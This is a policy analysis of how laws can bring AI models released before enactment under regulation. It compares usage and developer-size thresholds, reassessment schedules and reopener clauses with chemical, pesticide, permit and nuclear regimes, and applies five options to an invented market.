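| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more; 100 tonnes or more if classified as very toxic to aquatic life with lasting effects; 1 tonne or more if classified as causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm |
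| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes |

To qualify for these dates, a company had to pre-register in 2008, naming the substance and its expected tonnage band. Companies sent in more than two million pre-registrations, which gave the agency some idea of what to expect. By the last deadline it had received nearly 90,000 registrations covering about 21,500 substances, with about 33,000 of those registrations attributed to the final deadline. None of the three deadlines was postponed, unlike those for medical devices.

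Despite the high count, many dossiers had inadequate data. In 2018, two German federal agencies reported that about a third of the dossiers they had checked for high-volume chemicals failed at least one legal requirement. Companies had often given a weak reason for omitting a required study, or had relied on data from a supposedly similar substance. The European Chemicals Agency checked every dossier for completeness, but the law required it to examine the contents of only 5% in each tonnage band. The EU later raised this minimum to 20%. Most companies had never updated their dossiers, according to the Commission's 2018 review.

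An AI regulator could easily mistake the number of reports it receives for evidence of safety. If developers of 30 old models file test results, the regulator should repeat some of the tests itself before it concludes that anyone is safer.

REACH counts tonnage per company, so if ten unrelated importers each bring in 0.9 tonnes of a substance, nobody has to register any of the nine tonnes. An AI law that counted each host's use of an open-weight model separately would have the same gap. REACH also requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, so a company just over the first threshold doesn't face the full cost at once. A legislature could do the same for AI by requiring, say, incident reports at 5 million users and outside tests at 20 million.

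### User thresholds in EU law

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once designated, the service has four months to meet extra duties, which include assessing the risks it poses to society and paying for an outside audit. A service's launch date doesn't affect designation, and the first 19 services designated, in April 2023, included Facebook and Google Search, both much older than the law.

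Every six months, platforms have to publish their average user numbers for the previous six months. A service that shrinks keeps its designation until it has stayed below the threshold for a full year. These rules make it hard for a platform to escape designation because of one quiet month.

Counting users has still led to litigation. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, sells its own goods alongside those of other companies, and only the sale of other companies' goods made it a platform under the law. Zalando counted about 30 million relevant users, while the Commission counted 83 million. The EU's General Court agreed with the Commission in 2025 because Zalando could not show which customers had seen only its own goods. Likewise, if an AI developer can't separate Alder's users from those of its other models, the regulator should be able to count them all.

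The Digital Services Act can also apply to AI products. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. Recital 32 of the EU's July 2026 regulation gives the Commission power to enforce the AI Act where an AI system qualifies as a very large platform or search engine, or forms part of one. The starting point is then the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires. The recital sets out who supervises such a system and how, but doesn't end any exemption.

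Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria that the Commission considers when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. Two of them measure deployment scale, namely the number of registered end users and the model's reach in the EU market. The annex presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Commission can designate a model long after its release, and the extra duties normally begin when it informs the provider of the designation.

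Neither figure works as an automatic trigger, because the Commission still has to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. There is also little practice to learn from. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reports that the Commission decided to review its compute threshold this year and to set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria.

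### Five ways to measure scale

| Measure | What it tracks | Who can measure it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | How many people the model can affect directly | The developer; poorly for shared accounts and products built by others | Split the model into versions; drop the need to log in |
| Business customers | How many other products depend on the model | The developer and its resellers | Sell through a few large resellers |
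| Tokens served | How much work the model does | The developer or host, from billing records | Split versions; change how text is divided into tokens |
| Inference compute, the computation used to answer requests | How much computing power goes into the model's work | The host, and the cloud company that rents out the chips | Compress the model so that it does the same work with less |
| Developer size | The resources and total activity of the company | Auditors and tax authorities | Divide spending among companies; sell the old model |

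User counts will become less informative as AI agents do more of the work. Suppose 20 million people each use 100,000 tokens of input and output a month on Alder, for a total of two trillion. An agent that processes 400 tokens a second around the clock gets through about a billion a month, so 2,000 agents, possibly all belonging to one customer, would use Alder as heavily as those 20 million people.

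The number of business customers is a good measure of how much would break if the model failed. However, it gives little indication of how large those customers are, because a hospital chain and a one-person company each count once.

Inference compute is the hardest of the five measures for a developer to hide, since someone else often owns the chips. But it falls as software becomes more efficient. A developer could halve the computation behind each answer while doubling the number of people served, and total inference compute would not change. It may be better as a check on the other figures than as the trigger.

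The simplest way to evade a user threshold is to split a model into versions. Suppose the threshold is 20 million monthly users and Alder has 24 million. Its developer renames the model Alder Home for 13 million of them and Alder Work for the other 11 million, with slightly different tuning, so neither version reaches the threshold. The law can prevent this by adding together the users of every version that comes from the same large pre-training run, since the Commission already defines these versions as one model. It should also count users of compressed copies, and of smaller models that the developer trained to imitate Alder, if they are nearly as capable.

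The count should cover every host as well as the developer. For an open-weight model, the regulator could add up the tokens that commercial hosts report and apply the duties to the larger hosts. Nobody can count the copies on private machines, and download figures are a poor substitute because one person may download a model many times and another may share a single copy with thousands of people.

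Some ways of staying under a threshold are harmless. If Alder's developer moves five million users to a newer model that meets the rules, fewer people depend on the exempt one, as the legislature intended. The law needs to stop developers from relabelling users to stay under the threshold, but it has no reason to prevent moves like this.

The best single measure of scale for hosted models is probably the number of tokens served, summed over all versions and hosts and averaged over six months. A drafter could add a user threshold as an alternative trigger, so that the rule also covers a widely used chatbot whose users write short messages.

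### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan, a policy analyst and a law professor, would mostly avoid defining models. They propose that a law should apply to a company once it spends enough on AI research and development, for example $1 billion in a year. The company's duties would cover its activities as a whole.

Part of their case is that model-based thresholds go out of date. OpenAI released o1 alongside a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. Training compute is also getting harder to measure, because legislators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators understand company spending better than training methods.

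They also argue that many risks don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to guard a secret training method or to notice a saboteur on its staff. Two models that are each fairly harmless alone might be dangerous together, for instance if one has unpublished knowledge about pathogens and the other is good at carrying out long tasks.

Their comparison with banks and drug companies is especially helpful for existing models. A pill that has left the factory usually can't become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a bank's product can quickly become dangerous if the bank is badly run. A hosted model is more like the bank's product. Alder's safety in 2029 depends heavily on whether its developer still updates the filters and watches for misuse, which can't be inferred from its release date.

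Under this approach, nobody would have to decide whether a retrained Alder is a new model. The company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any model it was "training, storing, or deploying". It would also report big decisions made between these reports, whatever it called them. Old models would be covered from the first report, including retired ones whose weights the company had kept.

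Companies might split themselves up to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic, for example by treating companies under common control as one. They add that an attempt would be easy to spot because there are only a handful of firms at the frontier.

### The size thresholds in the FRONTIER Act

The House bill combines the two approaches. A company has to have trained a frontier model, or started to, before the bill applies to it at all. Its heavier duties then depend on its size over the previous 36 months:

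| Category | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both conditions in a row. The spending figure for large developers works out to about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, said it covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

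The drafters dealt with some kinds of gaming. Spending counts however a company treats it in its accounts, and it is measured over three years, so one year of low spending makes little difference. Affiliates' revenue and spending count too, but the July text defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. Laws usually say "directly or indirectly", and adding those words would fix the definition.

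The revenue condition leaves a larger gap. A company that had spent $3 billion and given its model away, earning only $40 million in three years, would not count as a large developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version, which is based only on spending, would cover that company.

A sale could also end an old model's coverage. If Alder's developer sold the model to an unrelated company that had never trained a frontier model, the buyer would not be a frontier developer under the bill, and the seller could say that Alder was no longer its model. A company with no safety staff might then be running Alder without any duties. A law that relies on developer size should therefore also cover anyone who acquires a frontier model or serves it commercially.

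### The little-used model that can do severe harm

The main objection to every measure of scale is that one user may be enough to cause severe harm. A model with 50,000 users could help one of them make a biological weapon. Other harms do grow with use. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice once in a million conversations, a service with a hundred times more conversations will do about a hundred times more damage. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recognises this difference and concludes that the way a model is deployed seldom reveals enough about its risks to define a legal category by itself.

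A trigger based only on deployment scale could also drive people who want dangerous help to obscure models, which wouldn't have to add filters. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their own proposal has a similar weakness, because rules for the largest companies will no longer be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers.

One answer is to follow REACH, whose deadlines depended on hazard as well as volume. One tonne of a known carcinogen had the same deadline as 1,000 tonnes of an ordinary chemical. An AI law could likewise end the exemption of any model that passes the usage threshold *or* shows a dangerous capability, however few people use it. If a model had to meet both conditions, the dangerous model with 50,000 users would remain exempt. California's SB 1047 changed from "or" to "and" during 2024. The May version covered models that passed either a compute threshold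 or a capability test. The final version narrowed the bill by dropping the capability test and requiring models to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold.

REACH also had a weakness that an AI law would have to avoid. Its early deadline applied to chemicals already classified as hazardous, so a low-volume carcinogen that nobody had tested could wait until 2018. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same difficulty about AI, since a developer whose duties depend on finding a dangerous capability has a good reason not to look for one.

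The law should therefore require the regulator to run a short screening test on every existing frontier model, including small ones. Suppose there are 30 such models and screening costs $200,000 each, or $6 million in all. If eight models exceed the usage threshold and screening finds dangerous capabilities in three others, 11 would need the full outside tests. At the earlier example's rate of about one existing model a month, evaluators could finish in 11 months, instead of the two and a half years needed to test all 30.

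A short test will miss some dangerous abilities, particularly those that appear only when a skilled person spends weeks with a model. The regulator can allow for this by setting a low threshold for sending a model on to the full tests. Sending on three models that turn out to be harmless would add three months to the queue, a modest delay if it means catching a harmful one.

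## Scheduling reassessments and writing reopeners

A screening test shows what evaluators could get a model to do with the tools they had at the time. If a legislature leaves a model exempt because of such a test, someone has to reassess the model later. A review clause must specify how often the regulator reviews each model, which events force an early review, who has to prove what, and what happens if the review is late.

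The last two choices get less attention but largely determine whether the clause works. Suppose Alder, the invented exempt model, comes up for review on 1 July 2029. If the regulator must prove that Alder is dangerous, and the exemption continues until it does, Alder's developer gains from every month of delay and has no reason to send its data promptly. If the developer must instead show by the deadline that the exemption is still justified, or lose it, the developer will want to file early. The incentives differ in this way even if both versions of the clause set the same review interval and list the same events.

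### Five regimes and their late-review rules

| Regime | How often | Who has to make the case | If the regulator is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticides | Every 15 years | The manufacturer, in principle | The product stays on sale |
| Existing US industrial chemicals | No schedule until 2016; now about three years per evaluation | The regulator | The chemical stays on sale |
| US water discharge permits | Every 5 years | The permit holder applies; the regulator justifies the limits | The old permit continues |
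| EU industrial permits | Within 4 years of new technical conclusions | Whoever wants a weaker limit than the conclusions allow | The plant usually runs on under its old permit |
| European nuclear reactors | At least every 10 years | The operator | The reactor usually keeps running |

In all five cases, the existing product or plant can normally stay in use while the regulator completes an overdue review. The cases differ more in who has to produce the evidence and what happens to an owner who fails to produce it.

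### Pesticides: a 15-year review in its twentieth year

In 1988 Congress ordered the EPA to re-register pesticides first approved before November 1984, on a schedule of about nine years. Manufacturers had to pay fees and supply any missing studies, and those that didn't could lose their registrations. One provision of the U.S. Code allows an extension of at most two years for submitting data, and only for "extraordinary circumstances" beyond the manufacturer's control. Manufacturers dropped more than a third of the roughly 600 groups of chemicals during the process. The EPA finished making re-registration decisions in 2008, about a decade late.

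The programme that followed has gone worse. Since 2007 the EPA has had to review every pesticide at least once every 15 years, so the deadline for the 726 groups of pesticides ("cases") already registered was 1 October 2022. Days before the deadline, EPA (2022) announced that pesticides without a finished review could stay on the market. Congress then moved the deadline to 1 October 2026.

The completion rate depends on whether interim decisions count. In April 2023, EPA (2023) reported final or interim decisions for all but 144 of the 726 cases. But an interim decision can leave out required work, such as assessing effects on endangered species. When newer pesticides due by 2026 are included, only 20% of 789 cases had a final decision. The agency blamed the delays on urgent work on disinfectants during the pandemic, late data from manufacturers, litigation and scientific complexity.

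A year before the new deadline, 639 of 799 cases had at least an interim decision and 160 had none, according to EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026). The agency almost certainly missed the deadline for many of those 160. Of the decided cases, 392 called for new protections, but manufacturers and the agency had put them fully into effect in only 89.

Shortages of money and staff explain part of this. Congress gave the pesticide programme about $138 million in fiscal 2025, less than the $166 million minimum that the law says should accompany industry fees. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (2026), a campaign group's press release, puts the programme's staff at 520, down from more than 900 in 2004. It reports roughly 150 final decisions among the original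 726 cases, mostly for disinfectants and lightly used or less toxic products, with the heavily used farm chemicals still awaiting decisions.

Congress may now postpone the deadline again. The farm bill that the House passed on 30 April 2026 would move it to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026). The compromise text that committee leaders released in early December keeps the five-year extension, according to Fox's *Despite Key Victories, Farm Bill Deal Perpetuates a Broken Food System* (2026), written for the environmental group Friends of the Earth. If the extension passes, the first 15-year cycle could take 24 years. Thirty organisations had asked Congress to extend the deadline only one year at a time, and only if the EPA made substantial progress on the most dangerous products.

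The reviews are worth doing. By the original 2022 deadline, EPA had imposed new restrictions on 70% of the conventional pesticides that had received a decision, and had cancelled some or all uses in 120 cases. Many of the unreviewed products probably need restrictions too, which makes the delays more harmful.

Pesticide law also rightly puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which has to persuade the judge at a cancellation hearing that its pesticide is safe enough. But a hearing comes only after the EPA has decided to act, so if the review never ends, the manufacturer never has to make that case.

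### Industrial chemicals and the asbestos ruling

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 industrial chemicals already in use stay on the market with no scheduled review. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the "least burdensome" measure that would adequately protect people.

The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. Nobody seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer, but the court held that the EPA had not properly examined milder measures for each product before choosing a ban. After this loss, the agency did not use the same power to ban another existing chemical for more than 25 years.

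Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016 and told the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without weighing costs. It also required the agency to keep evaluations under way and to finish each within three years, or three and a half with an extension. The EPA finished one of the first ten on time and none of the next 20. But in March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported. The lighter burden of proof made it possible for the EPA to act again, but the deadlines alone did not get it to act promptly.

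For new chemicals, by contrast, a slow review keeps the product off the market, because since 2016 companies have had to wait for the EPA's decision before selling them. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the agency completed 135 of these reviews in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before, and that the backlog grew by 19. The same staff shortage therefore lets old chemicals stay in use while holding up new ones, some of which may be safer.

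The EPA also depends on companies for data about old chemicals. In 2026 it gave manufacturers another year, until May 2027, to submit health and safety studies on a group of chemicals linked to human harm, according to The New Lede's *EPA delays reporting requirements for health-harming chemicals*. A reviewer can't finish on time without the studies, so any rule that sets a deadline for the decision also needs to set an earlier, enforceable one for submitting the evidence.

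### Permits for water and industry

A US factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, and the permit lasts at most five years. If the holder applies for renewal on time, normally 180 days before the permit expires, the old permit stays in force until the regulator decides. This is fair to a holder who has done everything required, but it also lets them keep outdated limits until the regulator acts. The EPA gave the Merrimack coal plant in New Hampshire a permit in 1992 that expired in 1997, and did not replace it until 2020. The agency has usually aimed to keep 90% of permits current, which allows for a backlog of up to 10%.

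The European Union ties reviews of industrial permits to progress in technology. The Commission periodically publishes conclusions on the best techniques available to an industry, with the emission levels they can achieve. National authorities then have four years to update the permits and make sure the plants comply. An authority may set a weaker limit only if an assessment shows that local or technical conditions would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit. Authorities must therefore justify leaving an old plant alone, which is the reverse of the US asbestos case.

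Authorities can still keep extending a deadline. Italy repeatedly gave the Ilva steelworks in Taranto more time to carry out measures required by its permit, while people nearby lived with the pollution. In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if the plant posed serious and significant dangers to health or the environment, Italy could not grant more extensions and had to suspend its operation. An AI law that lets models stay in service during a late review could make the same exception for any model known to pose a serious danger.

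### Ten-yearly reviews of reactors

Since a 2014 directive, EU law has required reactor operators to reassess the safety of each plant at least every ten years, though several countries required this long before. Under the regulator's supervision, the operator must check the plant against its existing design requirements and look for improvements, using operating experience, new research, evidence of ageing and current international standards. Under the US backfit test, by contrast, the regulator must justify most new demands.

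France shows how much scheduled reassessment can achieve for old equipment. In February 2021 its nuclear regulator set conditions for running the 32 oldest reactors beyond 40 years, using the safety goals of a much newer reactor design as the reference. The operator, EDF, is making the changes in stages. Some of the reactors had already passed 40 years by then, so the French reviews run late too. But EDF had to produce the studies and proposals, and it was negotiating with a regulator that could shut a reactor down.

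These industries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one clause. A country has only a few dozen reactors, each worth billions, whereas the EPA has hundreds of pesticide cases and far more chemicals. Still, owners fairly consistently produced evidence when they stood to lose something without it, as in pesticide re-registration. When only the regulator had a deadline, it usually missed it, with few consequences for anyone.

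### Why an unchanged model needs a second look

A pesticide molecule stays the same for 15 years, but scientists learn more about it. Similarly, researchers learn more about an AI model even when its weights don't change, and the model's surroundings change faster than a pesticide's.

Users find better ways to prompt a model over time. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues raised an existing OpenAI model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", with no further training. Better tools have a similar effect, so tests of Alder from 2027 could understate what it can do in 2029.

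Evidence about the model can also improve. Researchers may develop a test for an ability nobody had thought to measure, or find a dangerous ability in a closely related model. Access can also widen, for example if the developer cuts the model's price by 90% or, unseen by outsiders, gives its own staff a version without the usual refusals. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use such versions internally, sometimes letting them change code or start training runs.

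A model's risk can also fall. If software companies have fixed most of the flaws that Alder could find in 2027, it is less useful to an attacker in 2029. A review clause should let the regulator reduce duties as well as add them, which also gives developers a reason to cooperate.

### Model reports under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, contains the most detailed reassessment rules for AI so far. A signatory with a model that poses systemic risk gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the provider considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include:

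- a material change in capabilities, through further training, new tools or more computation per answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- better evaluation methods, or other developments that cast doubt on the earlier assessment.

These are good reopener events, and several can occur without any change to the weights. If the provider itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment.

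Under the Code, providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report. An older model that is no longer among its provider's most capable has no scheduled update. The Code therefore relies on the triggering events to catch new risks in old models, and on providers to notice those events. Kwon and Casper make the related criticism that providers decide for themselves what counts as a "material" change.

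Providers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a provider that retires such a model before then may never submit the report.

### Alerts and evaluations under Articles 90 to 93

The AI Act also lets outsiders start a review. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts.

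The Commission can then demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, either when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can require access through the model's API or by deeper means, including source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

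None of these four articles has a cut-off date, so the powers extend to old models. The text leaves some room for the provider of a 2024 model to argue that it does not have to comply until August 2027.

The weak point is that the Commission "may" act on an alert but has no deadline for deciding whether to, and the model stays in service meanwhile. The Commission also has to make the case for reducing a risk, which is reasonable for a recall because a recall can hurt many customers. That burden is harder to defend for a modest step such as repeating a test, where the provider could be asked to show why the old result still holds.

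### Audits and assessments in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House bill has two layers of outside checking, and both would cover models released before enactment.

Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year, starting when its safety framework is due, which is at least a year after enactment. The auditor would report on whether the developer has substantially followed that framework. Because the framework covers old models too, an auditor could ask about Alder. But if the framework requires little for older models, the developer could pass the audit while doing little about them. The bill sets a date for hiring the auditor but no deadline for finishing the report. Once the developer receives the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

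Very large developers face a more searching check. A government-licensed verification organisation would judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, and would report at least every six months. Three features would make this work as a reopener:

- The official in charge could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.
- The verifier would have seven days to report if new information or "emergent model capabilities" meant that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.
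- If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

The developer would have to answer each report in writing, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to. Under the bill, later regulations would set when the developer must carry out the verifier's recommendations. The Secretary must justify an emergency order in a written finding.

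The six-monthly assessments begin no earlier than a year after the government first licenses a verifier with room to take on a client. If licensing stalls, the assessments never begin, and by default developers carry on as before. A drafter could set a fallback date after which developers must use an unlicensed but independent expert.

California's and New York's laws offer less guidance here. Kwon and Casper note that developers must summarise the risks of internal use every quarter, but that neither law defines which changes require a new disclosure between summaries.

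### Choosing the events

A reopener works best if the event is easy to recognise and somebody has a duty to report it. For Alder, a list might look like this:

| Event | Possible threshold | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | A death, or damage above $1 million, to which Alder contributed | Developer, within 72 hours |
| Failed new test | Alder crosses the danger line on a test published since its last review | Evaluator |
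| Large rise in use | Tokens served double within six months | Developer and hosts |
| Better tools or prompting | A new method raises a dangerous-capability score by 10% | Anyone with evidence |
| Broken safeguard | A known bypass still works after 30 days | Developer or outside researcher |
| Theft of the weights | Any confirmed theft | Developer, within 72 hours |
| Better defences | A risk behind one of Alder's duties has clearly fallen | Developer, if it wants relief |

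Outsiders need a right to petition for an early review and a deadline by which the regulator must answer. In April 2026 the Environmental Working Group (2026) asked a federal court to force the EPA to decide the group's petition about the weedkiller glyphosate on oats, and argued that the agency had delayed by deferring to its scheduled review. US chemicals law avoids such delays for certain petitions by giving the EPA 90 days to grant or deny them, after which the petitioner can sue. An AI regulator could have 60 days to decide whether a petition justifies an early review.

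### How many reviews can the staff finish?

A drafter should work out staffing before choosing a reassessment interval. Suppose a regulator has 20 reviewers, each available for 42 weeks a year after leave and training, which gives 840 reviewer-weeks in total. Outside evaluators run the tests, and the reviewers check the results and decide what to require. A full review takes 40 reviewer-weeks.

Reviewing eight new models a year takes 320 reviewer-weeks. Six early reviews, at 20 reviewer-weeks each, take another 120. That leaves 400 for the 30 existing models.

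| Plan for the 30 existing models | Reviewer-weeks a year | Extra reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full review every year | 1,200 | 20 |
| Full review every two years | 600 | 5 |
| Full review every three years | 400 | None |
| Short check every year (5 weeks each), with full reviews of the five most worrying | 350 | None |

If the legislature required reassessments every two years without hiring more reviewers, 15 models would be due each year and staff would finish ten. After two years, ten of the 30 models would be overdue. Existing staff could probably keep up with a three-year schedule, but many hosted models would be retired before anyone reviewed them. The short yearly check better suits the number of staff and the lifespan of the models, and it would leave 50 weeks to spare.

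If a new hacking tool doubled the number of early reviews to 12, the regulator would need another 120 weeks. That would use up the 50 spare weeks and force it to put off about two full reviews. The EPA's pandemic work delayed its reviews in the same way, on a larger scale. The law should therefore rank the reviews in advance, so that any delays fall on the least worrying models rather than those with the most complicated files.

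Hiring more reviewers would cost little by the industry's standards. If each reviewer costs $250,000 a year, the five needed for a two-year cycle would cost $1.25 million a year, or about $42,000 for each existing model. A fee could cover this, but experience with the pesticide programme suggests that the funding would need protection, because fees meant to supplement a public budget can end up replacing part of it.

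### Certainty for developers

Developers can fairly object that an exemption open to review at any moment is worth very little. A company can't plan two years of service, or promise a hospital a stable product, if any news story about AI could start an investigation.

Fixed grounds for reopening and minimum intervals between reassessments address most of this concern. US water permit rules list the causes for which a regulator can modify a permit before it expires. One is information that was unavailable when the permit was issued and would have justified different conditions. The regulator then reopens only the affected conditions. Under a similar rule for AI models, a theft of Alder's weights would reopen its security duties but not its duties on training records.

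A clause for Alder that puts these pieces together could read:

> The exemption lasts two years and the regulator may renew it. At least 120 days before it expires, the developer must file current test results and show that the exemption is still justified. If the developer files late, the exemption ends on the expiry date. If the developer files on time and the regulator has not decided by that date, the exemption continues for 180 days under the interim safeguards and then ends. The regulator must open an early review within 14 days of learning of a listed event and decide within 90 days. In that review, it may change only the duties that the event concerns. It must leave at least 12 months between early reviews, except after a death, a theft of weights or a failed danger test.

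The clause treats a late developer more harshly than a late regulator because the developer is at fault only for its own delay. Its default can also be firmer than the one in pesticide law. Farmers lose a pesticide when its registration ends, but customers can keep using Alder after its exemption ends if its developer is willing to meet the requirements that the developer of Birch, its newer rival, has met since release. The 180 days give Alder's developer time to book evaluators.

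An overworked regulator might renew every exemption shortly before it expires, without careful review. The legislature can make this harder by requiring published reasons and recent test results for each renewal, and by having an auditor repeat a sample of the reviews.

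## Comparing the options on one set of models

The clauses are easiest to compare when each is applied to the same market. The market below has five models, and all its figures, including the shares of use, costs and risks, are invented.

### Five models and how their use changes

The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, as in the earlier examples, and exempts models released before that date. It requires outside tests, secure storage of the weights, and filters.

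| Model | Use at the start | At 12 months | At 24 months | At 36 months | Retrofit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship: a recent closed model | 40% | 30% | 15% | 5% | $40 million |
| Older closed model | 25% | 12% | 6% | 3% | $50 million |
| Open-weight model on several hosts | 20% | 18% | 14% | 10% | $25 million |
| Specialised fine-tune | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | $5 million |
| New regulated model and its successors | 10% | 35% | 60% | 77% | None |

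"Use" means a model's share of all tokens that developers and hosting companies serve, so it excludes copies people run on their own machines. The starting shares are for July 2027, the new model's first month on sale. The older closed model is the most expensive to retrofit because its records are incomplete and its weights are on poorly protected computers. A small company made the fine-tune for biology laboratories from an old open model that hardly anyone else still uses.

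Real markets may change faster than this. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analysed data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's tokens. On average, 35% of the ten models with the most tokens were still in the top ten 12 weeks later. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily.

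Other businesses move to new models more slowly. In March 2026, 22% of the organisations in *State of AI Engineering*, by the monitoring company Datadog, still used GPT-4o, and it was the most common model in the requests Datadog examined. OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT a month earlier. *State of AI*, an earlier OpenRouter study by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2026), also found that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than later groups did.

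The open-weight model's slow decline is more of a guess. Meta no longer updates or supports its Llama models, yet they are still the most downloaded Western open models, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. But downloads don't measure use, and Borri and colleagues found that OpenRouter users dropped newly adopted open and closed models at almost the same rate.

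### The five clauses applied in turn

In these calculations, a model counts as covered once it must meet the law's full duties. Every developer is assumed to retrofit its model when required, although some would withdraw theirs instead.

With **no end date**, coverage rises from 10% to 77% in three years without any retrofits, because customers move to newer models. The increase depends heavily on how fast they move. If businesses kept the older closed model at 20% of use at month 24 instead of 6%, and the difference came out of the new models' share, coverage that month would be 46% instead of 60%.

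Under a **24-month deadline**, developers don't have to do anything in the first year, so coverage at month 12 is the same as with no end date. Coverage rises to 100% at month 24. By then, the existing models' share of use has fallen from 90% to 40%, so developers pay for the retrofits after most of the exempt use has ended.

**With a trigger at 10% of use**, a developer has 12 months to comply once its model reaches that share, and the duties continue even if use later falls. The flagship, the older closed model and the open-weight model all exceed 10% at the start, so their developers must comply by month 12. The fine-tune never reaches 10%. If the duties lapsed whenever a model fell below 10%, coverage would drop to 89% at month 24 and 87% at month 36, after the developers had paid for the retrofits.

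The result also depends on whether the regulator counts tokens or spending. In April 2026, open-weight models accounted for 48.4% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 15.3% of its customers' spending. At those relative prices, the open-weight model's 20% of tokens would be about 5% of spending, and a trigger based on spending would leave it exempt.

A 10% trigger suits this invented market because a few models dominate it, but OpenRouter's market is much more fragmented. Borri and colleagues measure concentration by squaring each model's percentage share and adding the squares. For tokens, the total was 333 at the end of their data. A model with a 10% share adds 100 to that total, so at most three of the 400-odd models could have reached the trigger.

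**Annual reassessment with reopeners.** Suppose the regulator reviews all four existing models at month 12. It ends the exemptions for the flagship and the open-weight model and gives their developers six months to comply. It renews the other two exemptions because the older closed model is expensive to retrofit and is losing customers, and the fine-tune is small and has no known danger. A year later, it renews both again.

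These decisions are invented, and a stricter regulator would cover more models. If exemptions continued during the reviews and the reviews were never finished, the result would be the same as having no end date.

**A combined option** applies the 10% trigger, with 12 months to comply, and ends every remaining exemption at month 24. A reopener can end an exemption sooner if the regulator confirms a severe danger, even if few people use the model. This option omits annual reviews because they would add little when no exemption lasts more than two years.

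| Clause | Use covered at 12 months | At 24 months | At 36 months | Total retrofit cost | Existing models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | 35% | 60% | 77% | $0 | All four |
| 24-month deadline | 35% | 100% | 100% | $120 million | All four until month 24 |
| Trigger at 10% of use | 95% | 95% | 95% | $115 million | Fine-tune |
| Annual reassessment with reopeners | 35% | 89% | 92% | $65 million | Older closed model and fine-tune |
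| Combination | 95% | 100% | 100% | $120 million | Fine-tune until month 24 |

The combination costs the same as the deadline but covers 60 percentage points more use at month 12. Annual reassessment costs a little over half as much and still covers 92% of use by month 36, so it is a reasonable choice for a legislature that trusts the regulator to finish its reviews and judge them well.

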